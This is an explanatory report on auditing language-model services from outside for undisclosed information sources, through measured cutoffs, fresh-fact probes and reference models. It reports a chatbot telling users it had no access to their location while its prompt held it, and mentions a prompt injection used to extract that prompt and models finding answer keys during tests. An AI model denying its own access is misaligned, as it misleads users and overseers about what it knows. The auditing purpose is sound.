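# Telling from a model's answers whether it has information sources nobody disclosed

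## What an undisclosed source is and what an answer can reveal about it

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Its answers draw on what it learned in training and on any text the surrounding software gives it. Providers usually declare part of this by publishing the date at which the training data end, called the declared cutoff, and stating whether the product can search the web or read files. An undisclosed source is any route, not declared by the provider or by the person testing the model, through which information reaches the model's answers. People looking for such sources mostly have to work from outside, by asking the model questions and reading its answers.

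Suppose a company sells a model as offline. According to its documentation, the model has a training cutoff eleven months in the past and no web search, document stores or network connection. A customer asks who won last week's presidential election, and the model names the winner. Anthropic, in an update on election safeguards for its Claude models, explains that a model trained on a fixed dataset will not automatically know election results, though it can find and relay them when web search is on. The product may well have a hidden search engine, which is the obvious explanation, but seven others fit the same answer, several of them innocent. The customer cannot choose among them without knowing roughly what such a product consists of.

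### Where a model's information sits

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights alone. Any other information has to pass through the context window, the text that the model can take into account while it writes an answer. This text includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, which the operator puts at the start of every conversation and which the user normally can't see.

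Outside text can also enter the context window during a conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a store or a search engine and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a retriever picks perhaps five relevant passages for each question. In a tool call, the model itself starts the process by writing a request, such as a search query. The surrounding software then runs the request and adds the result to the context window.

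For each token (a word or part of one), a model computes the probability of every possible continuation. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, with the text. They carry more information than the text does, but an auditor cannot count on having them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed the main services in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the twenty most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

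### How the winner's name could have got there

A model's weights may include text from after its declared cutoff. Providers train in stages, and the declared cutoff may describe only the largest stage. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) put 1,713 questions about dated news events to a range of models and looked for the event dates at which the answers got worse. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the answers got worse at September 2021, its declared cutoff, and again at April 2022, which suggests that its training included some text from the months between. This explanation would be the first thing to check for a fact eight or nine months old, but it is unlikely for an election only a week old, because somebody would have had to retrain and redeploy the model within days.

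The operator may have written the fact into the system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) provides an example. The version of November 9, 2026 gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of January 2025, but also names the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two newer models in June 2026 and restored it on July 1, and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The model could therefore answer a question about the suspension correctly without searching, even though it happened about seventeen months after the cutoff. It might fail to answer the same question through the programming interface (API) that developers use, because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts of its apps do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes these prompts, which makes them a disclosed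 source, but a model whose provider published nothing could give identical answers.

The user may have supplied the answer. People paste in news articles and forget them, or they ask leading questions. If a man and a woman are competing in an election, "what does her victory mean for taxes?" reveals the winner. With memory features, the information may also come from an earlier conversation. The settings that the Haiku prompt lists include a search through past chats and a memory that the software generates from chat history. An auditor who uses an everyday account with these switched on can easily contaminate the test.

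Another possible source is a retrieval store. The vendor may have connected the model to a news archive or a document collection updated nightly, and Jiang and colleagues note that services often do not disclose whether retrieval is on. A search tool is similar, but it lets the model issue its own queries. Open network access is even less restricted. If the product can run code on a machine that can reach the internet, information can come in even if nobody installed a search function.

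The customer may also be talking to a different model. Cai and colleagues call this model substitution: the provider advertises and bills one model and serves another. This happens among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at three such services, and 45.83 per cent of them failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its responses to specially written queries. They caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim about the model behind an endpoint but does not prove it. Substitution does not readily explain surplus knowledge, though. The usual motive is to save money, and *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a test for such swaps, describes the typical substitute as an older release, a smaller sibling or a cheap model from another family. Most of these would have less information about last week's events.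 The explanation works only if the substitute is newer or has a search tool.

Finally, the model may have guessed. With two candidates in the race, a coin toss picks the winner half the time, and a model that has read eleven-month-old polls may do better. Pęzik and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a tennis semi-final, which only two players could win. They also report a larger test that gives a rough idea of how often luck produces correct answers. One model, a further-trained version of a Mistral model, earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9 per cent) about events after its cutoff. They attribute these to guesses and to errors by the automatic grader. One correct name is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't establish that the model has an undisclosed source.

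### Undisclosed and unauthorised

Asking a model whether it can search, or which model it is, doesn't settle the question, because the system prompt can shape the reply as it can any other output. When Cai and colleagues told three models in the system prompt that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models became much less accurate at naming their real makers. Direct questions about technical details, such as a model's size, produced reliable answers less than 5 per cent of the time.

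A chatbot can wrongly deny having a source that it is allowed to use, as a case from 2023 shows. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, reported that Snapchat's chatbot assured users that it had no access to their location and then told one of them where to find the nearest McDonald's. David An, a software developer and student, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt by using a prompt injection, an input written to override a model's instructions. The system prompt contained the user's city and local time, and an instruction not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. In *An Explainer* (2023), Snap replied that the chatbot had access to location only if the user had already given Snapchat permission. The company also changed the chatbot to make clear when it had a user's location.

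According to Snap, the location data were authorised, but the chatbot did not disclose them to the person asking about them. Unauthorised access means the use of a source that the rules of a deployment or test forbid, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, an evaluator may openly give a model web search so that it can read software manuals, but forbid it to look up the answer key. If the model finds the key, the source is declared but the use is unauthorised. The offline model's hidden search engine would be undisclosed, and also unauthorised if the contract promises an offline product. A model's answers can help to establish that it received information, but establishing whether the access was authorised requires checking the contracts, test rules and privacy settings.

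### Who asks, and what they can see

The customer in the invented case wants to check a provider's claim. Such a customer normally has black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read outputs but can't see the weights, the full prompt, the logs or the network traffic. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the customer sees only the request, the final output, and the figures the provider chooses to report, such as the number of tokens on the bill. Tool calls and intermediate steps stay hidden. The paper measured four OpenAI reasoning models and found between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token. A billing record might list a search call, but that record comes from the provider being audited. The customer does control which questions to ask, when to ask them and how many times to repeat them.

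Many tests of ability are meant to be closed-book, so an evaluator worries that the model will look up answers instead of relying on reasoning and the knowledge stored in its parameters. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both score 92 per cent, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. According to the paper, a model can pick up answers during a test from files left in the test environment, from the open web, or by breaking through the isolation around it. Evaluators who run the test software themselves, as they often do, can read the transcript, where search queries and retrieved addresses usually show up in the first two cases. Those who test through a vendor's API can see no more than a customer can of what happens on the vendor's machines. The paper treats this kind of leak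 as a property of a single run, so a clean result in one run does not show that the next will be clean.

The third party is an owner of data, such as a newspaper that suspects a chatbot of drawing on its paid archive without permission. The newspaper has the same access to the chatbot as any member of the public. Unlike the customer, though, it knows the suspected source in detail, including the exact wording, the date of publication, who held copies, and any errors peculiar to its own version. It can also mark new articles before publishing them. The difficulty is that the chatbot may have got the text from its training data, a retrieval store, or another site that copied it, and these have different legal and practical consequences.

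### Why a positive finding weighs more than a negative one

In all three situations, if a model shows knowledge that only one route could have supplied, that is strong evidence for the route, but failure to show such knowledge is only weak evidence against it.

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) gave four OpenAI and Anthropic models a web search tool and asked them 288 questions whose correct answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. The models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of the questions. Roughly a hundred answers across the four models came without a search, and none was correct, so a correct answer to one of these questions reliably showed that the model had searched. Wrong answers were much less informative. The models answered only 60.8 to 71.4 per cent of the questions correctly, even though they had the tool and nobody was trying to hide it. An auditor who asked one of these models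 a single question from the set, and took a wrong answer to mean that it had no search tool, would have been mistaken about a third of the time.

Failed searches are only one reason why a source may not show. A model can also have the newer information but leave it out of an answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which changed the official map. It reports that a plainly worded closed-book question "would report most knowers as outdated", because the models default to the old map unless the question names the reform. Instructions can have a similar effect. The Haiku prompt tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after January 2025 when it cannot check them. A source may also be used only occasionally. *API-TAIL* identifies a provider that substitutes another model on a small share of requests as the hard case, because most responses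 are then genuine. A search tool that runs rarely is hard to detect for the same reason. If it runs at random on one request in fifty, a set of ten questions will miss it about four times in five.

The strong half of the rule applies only when a single route could have supplied the fact. The election winner doesn't meet this condition, because within a day of the vote the name was in newspapers, on web pages, in other people's prompts and perhaps in the customer's own chat history. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the name didn't come from the declared weights, but it doesn't identify the source. A made-up word that exists in only one private document would identify that document. Much of the skill in the methods below is in finding or creating facts that only one source could supply. The table omits guessing because auditors guard against it by asking several independent questions,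 each with many possible answers.

| Method | What the auditor does | Route it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the effective cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge of events falls away | Asks about dated events and looks for the drop | Training later than declared; sometimes a different model behind the name |
| Fresh-fact probe | Asks for something that did not exist before a known date and that nobody could have predicted | Search tool, network access, or a retrieval store or system prompt with recent additions |
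| Canary | Plants a unique string or invented fact in one place and watches for it in answers | Whichever route leads to the marked place |
| Membership inference | Tests whether the answers depend on one particular text | Training data or a retrieval store containing that text |
| Comparison with a reference model, one known to lack the suspected source | Puts the same questions to both and compares the answers | Retrieval in general; a different model behind the name |

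## Measuring where the model's own knowledge ends

A correct answer about a recent event suggests an undisclosed source only if the model's weights should not contain that information. An auditor therefore first has to find out where the knowledge in the weights ends, because the provider's declared cutoff may be too early or too late. Suppose the provider declares a cutoff of June 2025. If it kept adding training text until October, an auditor who relies on the June date will mistake correct answers about August for signs of a hidden search engine. If the training data instead contain almost nothing from after January, correct answers about April and May probably came from another source, but the auditor will attribute them to the weights because those months fall before the declared cutoff.

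The date when a model's knowledge ends can come from the provider's documents, the model itself, or a test. These dates often differ by months and sometimes by years.

### Declared dates

A model's declared cutoff is the easiest date to get, and evaluators often rely on it. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could work out the central idea of a research paper by asking yes-or-no questions. It used only papers that first appeared after August 31, 2025, later than all six models' reported cutoffs, so that no model should have seen the answers in training. This safeguard works only if no provider trained a model on data from after its reported cutoff.

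Some providers publish no knowledge cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues found none for the DeepSeek and Mistral models in their 2025 test, and for one AI21 model they found two dates in different documents, March and August 2024.

According to the European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The rules for such models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider who trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially, and must include the date of the update. A dated update can show an auditor that further training explains a model's newer knowledge, but it may appear months after the training and is still the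 provider's own account.

### The model's account of itself

Asking the model for its cutoff is easy, but the answer is no more reliable than its answers about its maker or tools. The model has no record of its training to look up, and its statements about individual facts have the same weakness.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured how far to trust such statements. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model chose among three or four possible answers. In another, every answer appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. For the main accuracy score, they excluded the 47 per cent of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

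GPT-5 chose correctly on 76 per cent of the remaining facts, where chance would give about 27 per cent, yet it claimed to know only 38 per cent of the full set. It also chose correctly on 61 per cent of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure, 55.51. Smaller models overstated their knowledge. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71 per cent of the facts and scored 36 per cent.

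An auditor might suspect a concealed lookup when a model denies knowing a figure and then gives it exactly. GPT-5 did this, but its figures almost certainly came from memory. Its accuracy on the facts it disclaimed was 75 per cent up to the third quarter of 2024, where its measured knowledge ended, and 33 per cent afterwards. A working search tool would have kept supplying correct figures after that date. Snapchat's chatbot, by contrast, denied having the user's location although the location was in its prompt. Because the denials sound much alike, an auditor needs a measurement to tell such cases apart.

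Instructions also change what a model claims to know more easily than they change what it knows. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each fact, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date therefore doesn't reliably show an auditor how it would answer without that knowledge.

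### Asking about the news, week by week

To build LLMLagBench, the news test that found two drops for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turned selected stories into about 8,400 candidate questions, and people checked them and kept 1,713. Each question had to be impossible to answer accurately before the news broke. For example, "Who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024?" is suitable, but a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 is not, because the holiday falls on the same date every year.

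The test has about seven questions for each week. The prompt tells the model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it does not know. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with the correct one and gives it 2 for full agreement, 1 for partial and 0 for none. To check this automatic grader, Pęzik and colleagues had two people score 500 of the questions. Agreement was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. In a separate pass, the grader marks refusals and evasive replies.

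The scores, in order of event date, form a long and noisy series. To find the dates at which its average shifts, Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which cuts the series into segments so as to minimise a penalised cost. In its standard form for shifts in an average, the cost is

Q = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₛ + β(s − 1)

Here s is the number of segments, so s − 1 is the number of changepoints, the dates where one segment ends and the next begins. Each C is the sum of the squared differences between the scores in a segment and that segment's average. The penalty β is a fixed amount added for each changepoint, so adding a changepoint lowers the total only if it reduces the sum of the C terms by more than β. Without the penalty, the total would be lowest if every score had its own segment, because every C would then be zero. The algorithm saves time by discarding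 candidate dates as soon as they can no longer belong to the best solution.

### Three invented curves

Suppose three models have a declared cutoff at the end of August 2025, and an auditor asks each about events from every month of that year. The table gives their average scores.

| Month of 2025 | Ordinary cutoff | Two partial drops | No drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| February | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
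| March | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| April | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| May | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| June | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| July | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| August | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| September | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| October | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| November | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| December | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

For the model with an ordinary cutoff, treating the whole year as one segment gives a scatter of 5.66. A changepoint after August reduces the scatter to 0.05, so the total is 0.55 with the penalty β set at 0.5. Further changepoints could reduce the scatter by at most 0.05 and would each add a penalty of 0.5, so the algorithm stops there. The result agrees with the declared date.

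For the model with two partial drops, a single changepoint after August gives a total of 1.27. Changepoints after April and August together give a lower total, 1.05, so the algorithm reports both. With a penalty of 1.0, the totals would be 1.77 and 2.05, and the algorithm would report only August. The number of cutoffs it reports therefore depends partly on the penalty the auditor chooses.

For the model whose scores never drop, the algorithm's objective is 0.06 with one segment, and any changepoint would add at least 0.5. The algorithm therefore reports none, even though the declared cutoff is four months before the end of the series. Either a search tool that fills the gap or training data that run to December would produce this curve. To tell which, the auditor would need questions about events after the model's release. Real search tools also fail on some questions. If this one failed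 often, the scores would drop in September but stay well above zero, which could be mistaken for a partial cutoff.

### What the 2025 tests found

The table shows three of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested in 2025. All three now have newer successors.

| Model (provider) | Declared | Self-reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
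| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4 behaved much like the invented model with an ordinary cutoff. Its average score stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, while its refusals rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent. The cutoff date it gave was about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff date almost three years before the declared one, and its measured knowledge ended ten months before the declared date. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training data may well include some text from 2024, but too little for reliable answers.

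Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later text. Two features of their data make this explanation doubtful.

The model's refusals rose from 28.7 to 46.8 per cent at the February 2023 changepoint. If a refusal scores zero, dividing each average score by the share of questions the model attempted gives about 1.75 before and after that date, so the answers it did give were as good as before. The model may have known less about 2023 and 2024 and declined where it was unsure, or its later training may have made it cautious about anything recent. We can't tell which from the scores. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives roughly 0.77 before its changepoint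 and 0.28 after, so its answers themselves got worse.

On the public leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, seventeen models from at least ten companies have their first changepoint in February 2023. Ten companies are unlikely to have all changed their training data in the same month. The questions about the spring of 2023 may be harder, or the web text available to everyone may cover that period less well. A drop shared by many unrelated models is therefore weak evidence about any one of them.

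The leaderboard also has newer runs, with models released up to December 2025 and questions up to October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, shows a clean drop in December 2024. GPT-5, with a declared cutoff at the end of September 2024, declines gradually. Its monthly average was 1.46 in June 2024, 0.91 in July, 0.51 in September and 0.03 in December. PELT reports changepoints in June and October, but it may only be fitting steps to a slope. Claude Opus 4.5 has the largest gap of the three between its declared cutoff and its drop in scores. Anthropic declares August 2025, but the model's scores fall from 1.50 in December 2024 to 0.62 in February 2025 and 0.14 in May.

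An auditor who assumed that Opus 4.5's knowledge ended in August would expect correct answers about June and July of that year, and so would not notice if a hidden search tool supplied them.

### Asking the same question twenty times

The news test needs a large set of questions that somebody has to keep up to date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, uses a smaller test to locate the cutoff, as part of an audit of models that make financial judgements about past dates. For each month from January 2005 to June 2026, Jia gives the model only the date and asks 20 times which way the market then moved, at a setting that lets the answers vary. The month's recall rate is the share of answers that offer a remembered outcome. The effective cutoff is the last month with a recall rate above 0.1, meaning at least three of the 20 answers.

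Because a market can only go up or down, a model that guesses will offer plenty of outcomes. Jia therefore also checks whether the outcomes are right. For each month before the cutoff, the method compares the majority direction among the model's answers with what happened, and it reports a cutoff only if the matches beat chance. Three small Llama models failed this check, with hit rates of 43, 48 and 50 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B, released in 2024, still gave outcomes in about 54 per cent of its answers about months from 2025 onwards. Without the check, it would have seemed to have a live source of market news.

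The other twelve models had measured cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Providers had published cutoff dates for seven of them. Five of the measured cutoffs were earlier than the published ones, one matched, and one was a month later.

| Model | Declared | Measured by Jia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months early |
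| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months early |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month late |

The date for Claude Sonnet 5 is the one up to which Anthropic says the model's knowledge is reliable. Anthropic gives a separate date for the training data, and so acknowledges that the two differ.

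The threshold of 0.1 is a convention. Moving it between 0.05 and 0.2 shifted the measured cutoff by no more than a month for nine of the twelve models, but by up to nine months for one, Kimi-K2.6. Jia also repeated the test on three models after reducing the random variation in their answers, and one model's cutoff moved by four months. Auditors who want to compare two models, or the same model at two dates, need to keep the threshold and the level of random variation fixed.

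The test is cheap. The full audit, which measures several things besides the cutoff, cost $19.30 for GPT-5.4-mini, $29.45 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least $115 for GPT-5.5.

### Why measured dates tend to come early

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* and found two reasons why it often precedes the declared cutoff. For each source of training text, such as Wikipedia, a model's effective cutoff is the date of the version it matches best. To find that date for Wikipedia, they collected 5,000 heavily edited articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model predicts a text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective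 cutoff for Wikipedia.

This calculation requires the probability the model gives to each successive token of a page the auditor supplies. Neither written answers nor the short lists of likely tokens that some services return with the model's reply contain these probabilities. The method therefore suits models whose weights are public and does not work on most commercial products.

Cheng and colleagues could, however, look up the causes when the training data was public. The training data of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the 7-billion-parameter model best matched the versions from mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from before 2023. New crawls of the web pick up a lot of old text, and the filters that should remove duplicates miss copies with small differences, so old versions of a page can outnumber the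 newest one many times over.

Coverage also varies by subject. Llama 3.3 70B has a declared cutoff of December 2023. Its performance on the general news questions of Pęzik and colleagues last dropped in September 2023, but on the economic facts that Qian and colleagues used, it fell to chance after the middle of 2021. The difference in methods may account for some of this gap, but two years is a large gap. If the suspicious answers concern share prices, a baseline built from general news can be badly wrong.

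Models' knowledge of obscure subjects lags even further. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tracks whether models know the puzzle titles from Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest that a university Linux group has organised since 2014. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first of the models to list real titles, including about nineteen from 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right founding year but invented the puzzles. When a new release suddenly has such knowledge, its training probably included the relevant pages for the first time. An auditor who knew only that the previous release had failed could easily mistake the new knowledge for evidence of a new connection to the web.

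### Small models

The drop is harder to see in small models because their scores are low to begin with. Pęzik and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, both with a declared cutoff of August 2024. The larger, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 0.88 to 0.13 in May 2024. The smaller, with 4 billion, fell only from 0.36 to 0.14, and PELT placed the change in January 2024. After its changepoint, the smaller model refused 12.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 46.1 per cent for the larger, so it tried to answer most of them without knowing the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 over the whole period and produced no changepoint. The invented model with a search tool also has a flat curve, but its scores are high, so the auditor can tell the two apart.

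Qian and colleagues made models choose among fixed answers, which removes the problem of refusals but raises the score a model can get by guessing. Even with this method, there is little to measure in a weak model. The two small Qwen models they tested scored 36 and 37 per cent overall, against a chance level of about 27 per cent, and stayed close to chance across the whole timeline.

### Measuring a service that may already be searching

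All these methods assume that the answers come from the model's weights. Jia warns that several services released in 2026 turn on retrieval or tools by default, and requires testers to switch them off and record the setting. An auditor who suspects a hidden source cannot be sure that the switch works. If it doesn't, the measured date describes the whole service, including anything it looks up, and a search tool will make that date later.

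A measured cutoff several months before the declared one is common and needs no special explanation. A measured cutoff after the declared one is worth investigating only if the gap is large enough. In Jia's test, with retrieval off, GPT-5.4-mini's measured cutoff was one month later than its declared one. In the 2025 news test, Grok-3's was one month later, and the later of Grok-4's two changepoints was two months later. Differences of that size are within the error of the methods. Even a large gap does not establish that a model can search, because further training can also produce one, as it probably did with the seven-month gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

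If the weights are public, the auditor can measure the baseline by running them on a disconnected machine. Their release date also sets a firm limit, since a file published in March cannot contain news from April. The limit is weaker for a model available only through a provider's service, because the provider can replace the weights without changing the model's name. The auditor then has to date the baseline and repeat the measurement whenever the suspicious answers come from a later month than the test.

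## Asking about facts newer than the model

Once an auditor knows roughly when the knowledge in a model's weights ends, the most direct test is a fresh-fact probe, a question about a later event that nobody could have predicted. A correct answer suggests that the model received the fact after training, and the age of the fact helps narrow down how.

### Choosing the fact

The auditor needs a fact that is newer than every plausible cutoff, with a documented publication time, ideally to the minute, and an official record to check the answer against. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5's training data run to July 2025, although its system prompt gives January 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge. A correct answer about April 2025 could therefore come from the model's weights, so an auditor testing that model should use facts from August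 2025 or later.

This rule also applies to exact figures, because models remember many share prices to the cent, as GPT-5 did with Intel's. One question in *ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark of whether models can reason as if from an earlier date, sets the date as December 30, 2021 and asks Claude 3.5 for Apple's share price a year later. The model gave the exact price, 129.93, because Anthropic trained it after that later date. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) documents similar recall in GPT-4o for the closing levels of the main US stock indices.

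A fact can also be newer than the model and still be predictable. The press may name a company's next chief executive months before the appointment takes effect, and the International Olympic Committee names host cities years ahead. The current date is useless as a probe because a model can give it without looking anything up. Anthropic's published prompts, for example, contain a placeholder that the software replaces with the date and time.

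### The chance of guessing

For each question, the auditor estimates how often a model without the suspected source would be right. Suppose polls and betting odds gave the eventual winner of an election a 90 per cent chance. A model trained on those forecasts could name the favourite and be right nine times in ten without the suspected source, so a correct answer is very weak evidence that the model has it.

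An exact closing price is much better. Suppose a share stood at $200 when the model's knowledge ended, and its price typically moves by 30 per cent in a year. Over six months the standard deviation is 30 per cent times the square root of one half, or about $42. If the possible prices follow a bell curve, the best single guess is right with a probability of about

p = t / (σ√(2π))

Here t is the smallest price step, $0.01, and σ is the standard deviation, $42, so the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10,500. If yesterday's closing price is in the prompt, σ shrinks to about $3.80 and the chance rises to about 1 in 950. If σ is still $42 but the auditor accepts any answer within $2 of the true price, the chance rises to about 1 in 26.

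A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, all equally likely. Past prices and expert opinion don't help anyone guess the next result.

The hardest values to guess come from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times so that anyone can check them afterwards. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the institute's prototype, which posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a sequence number, a time stamp, a digital signature and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous value. The hashes link the values in a chain, so even NIST could not change an old one without detection. The auditor can therefore show when each value was created. The chance of guessing a whole value is 1 in 2⁵¹². Since a language model may miscopy so long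 a string, the auditor can ask for only the first eight hexadecimal characters, which represent 32 bits.

| Probe | Chance that one guess is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Election winner, 90 per cent favourite | 9 in 10 | Old polls are enough to answer it |
| Election winner, two equal candidates | 1 in 2 | A coin toss is enough half the time |
| Share price after six months, within $2 | 1 in 26 | Lenient marking |
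| Share price after six months, to the cent | 1 in 10,500 | Recent prices in the prompt make it easier |
| Lottery draw, six numbers from 49 | 1 in 13,983,816 | A search tool may not find a minor lottery |
| First eight characters of a beacon value | 1 in 4,294,967,296 | The product may be able to search but not to open NIST's address |

These chances apply to one question asked once. An auditor who asks for the share price a hundred times, and counts any correct answer as a success, raises the chance of being misled by a lucky guess up to a hundredfold.

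Ordinary news questions have no such formula, so the auditor has to measure how often a model without the source gets them right. Pęzik and colleagues measured a rate of 7.9 per cent for one model after its cutoff, a figure that includes marking errors. They give the example of a question about when George Foreman died. A model replied that he was still alive as of 2025, which was reasonable given its training data, but an automatic grader could mistake that for a faithful answer. Questions with a number or a name as the answer avoid this problem, because a program can check for an exact match with the correct answer.

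### Putting the question

The auditor should start a new conversation with memory and past chats switched off, attach nothing, and offer no list of possible answers. Reacting to a near miss can also give the answer away. Fifteen replies of "higher" or "lower" are enough to pick out one price among 20,000, so a model with no access to current prices could still find the right one to the cent.

The auditor should ask the same question, in the same words and at about the same time, of a reference model that lacks the suspected source, such as a model with public weights running offline. If the reference model also answers correctly, the wording probably reveals the answer or the fact was easier to predict than it looked, and the auditor should discard the question.

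It also helps to put the same question to a service that openly has web search. If that service can't find the fact either, the tested model's failure to find it is weak evidence that it has no search of its own. Kale used a similar check when building the *Look It Up* questions, keeping a question only if a simple Google search returned the new answer in the first one or two results.

Wording affects whether a model searches, so Kale's questions include words such as "currently". To test whether questions about the 2026 US midterm elections triggered web search, Anthropic wrote over 200 prompts with three variations of each. An auditor can likewise ask for each fact in three ways.

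### Facts in the system prompt

A model can correctly answer a well-chosen question without having an undisclosed source, and the system prompt is the first place to look for an explanation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of its documentation, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. It also contains a notice about Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026, which gives June 30 as the date the US Department of Commerce lifted the export controls that led to the suspension. Opus 5 could therefore give the exact date the controls ended, a month after its cutoff, without searching.

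Operators can also update these notices quickly. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public history of Claude's prompts, quoted this one on August 9, less than six weeks after the last event in it. The list of Anthropic's newest models changed even faster. The October 30 version lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the newest model in the Fable line, and the November 9 version lists Fable 5.2. An auditor who asked about the newest Fable model on both dates would have seen the answer change within ten days, without any search or retraining.

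If the published prompt contains the fact, that settles the matter. If it doesn't, the fact may be in a part that the provider has not published. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search off. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentions. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that the software adds when certain features are on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but such detailed rules must have had some source.

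A better check is to ask about other events from the same time that an operator would have no reason to mention in the system prompt. If Opus 5 gives the day the export controls ended but none of that week's football World Cup scores, it is probably relying on a notice in the prompt, since a search tool would find both. If the provider uses its system prompt only in its apps, as Anthropic does, the auditor can also repeat the question through the API.

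### A ladder of ages

One correct answer about a recent event can show that new information reached the model, but the auditor can learn more about how it got there by asking about events that are months, days and minutes old. The auditor then repeats the test with new questions a week later.

| Route | Months old | Days old | Minutes old | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training later than declared | Right up to a certain date | Wrong | Wrong | Same end date |
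| System prompt updated by hand | Right on a few topics | Wrong, unless the operator has just added the topic | Wrong | Same topics, perhaps one more |
| Store refreshed periodically | Right on what the store covers | Right up to the last refresh | Wrong | End date has moved forward in a step |
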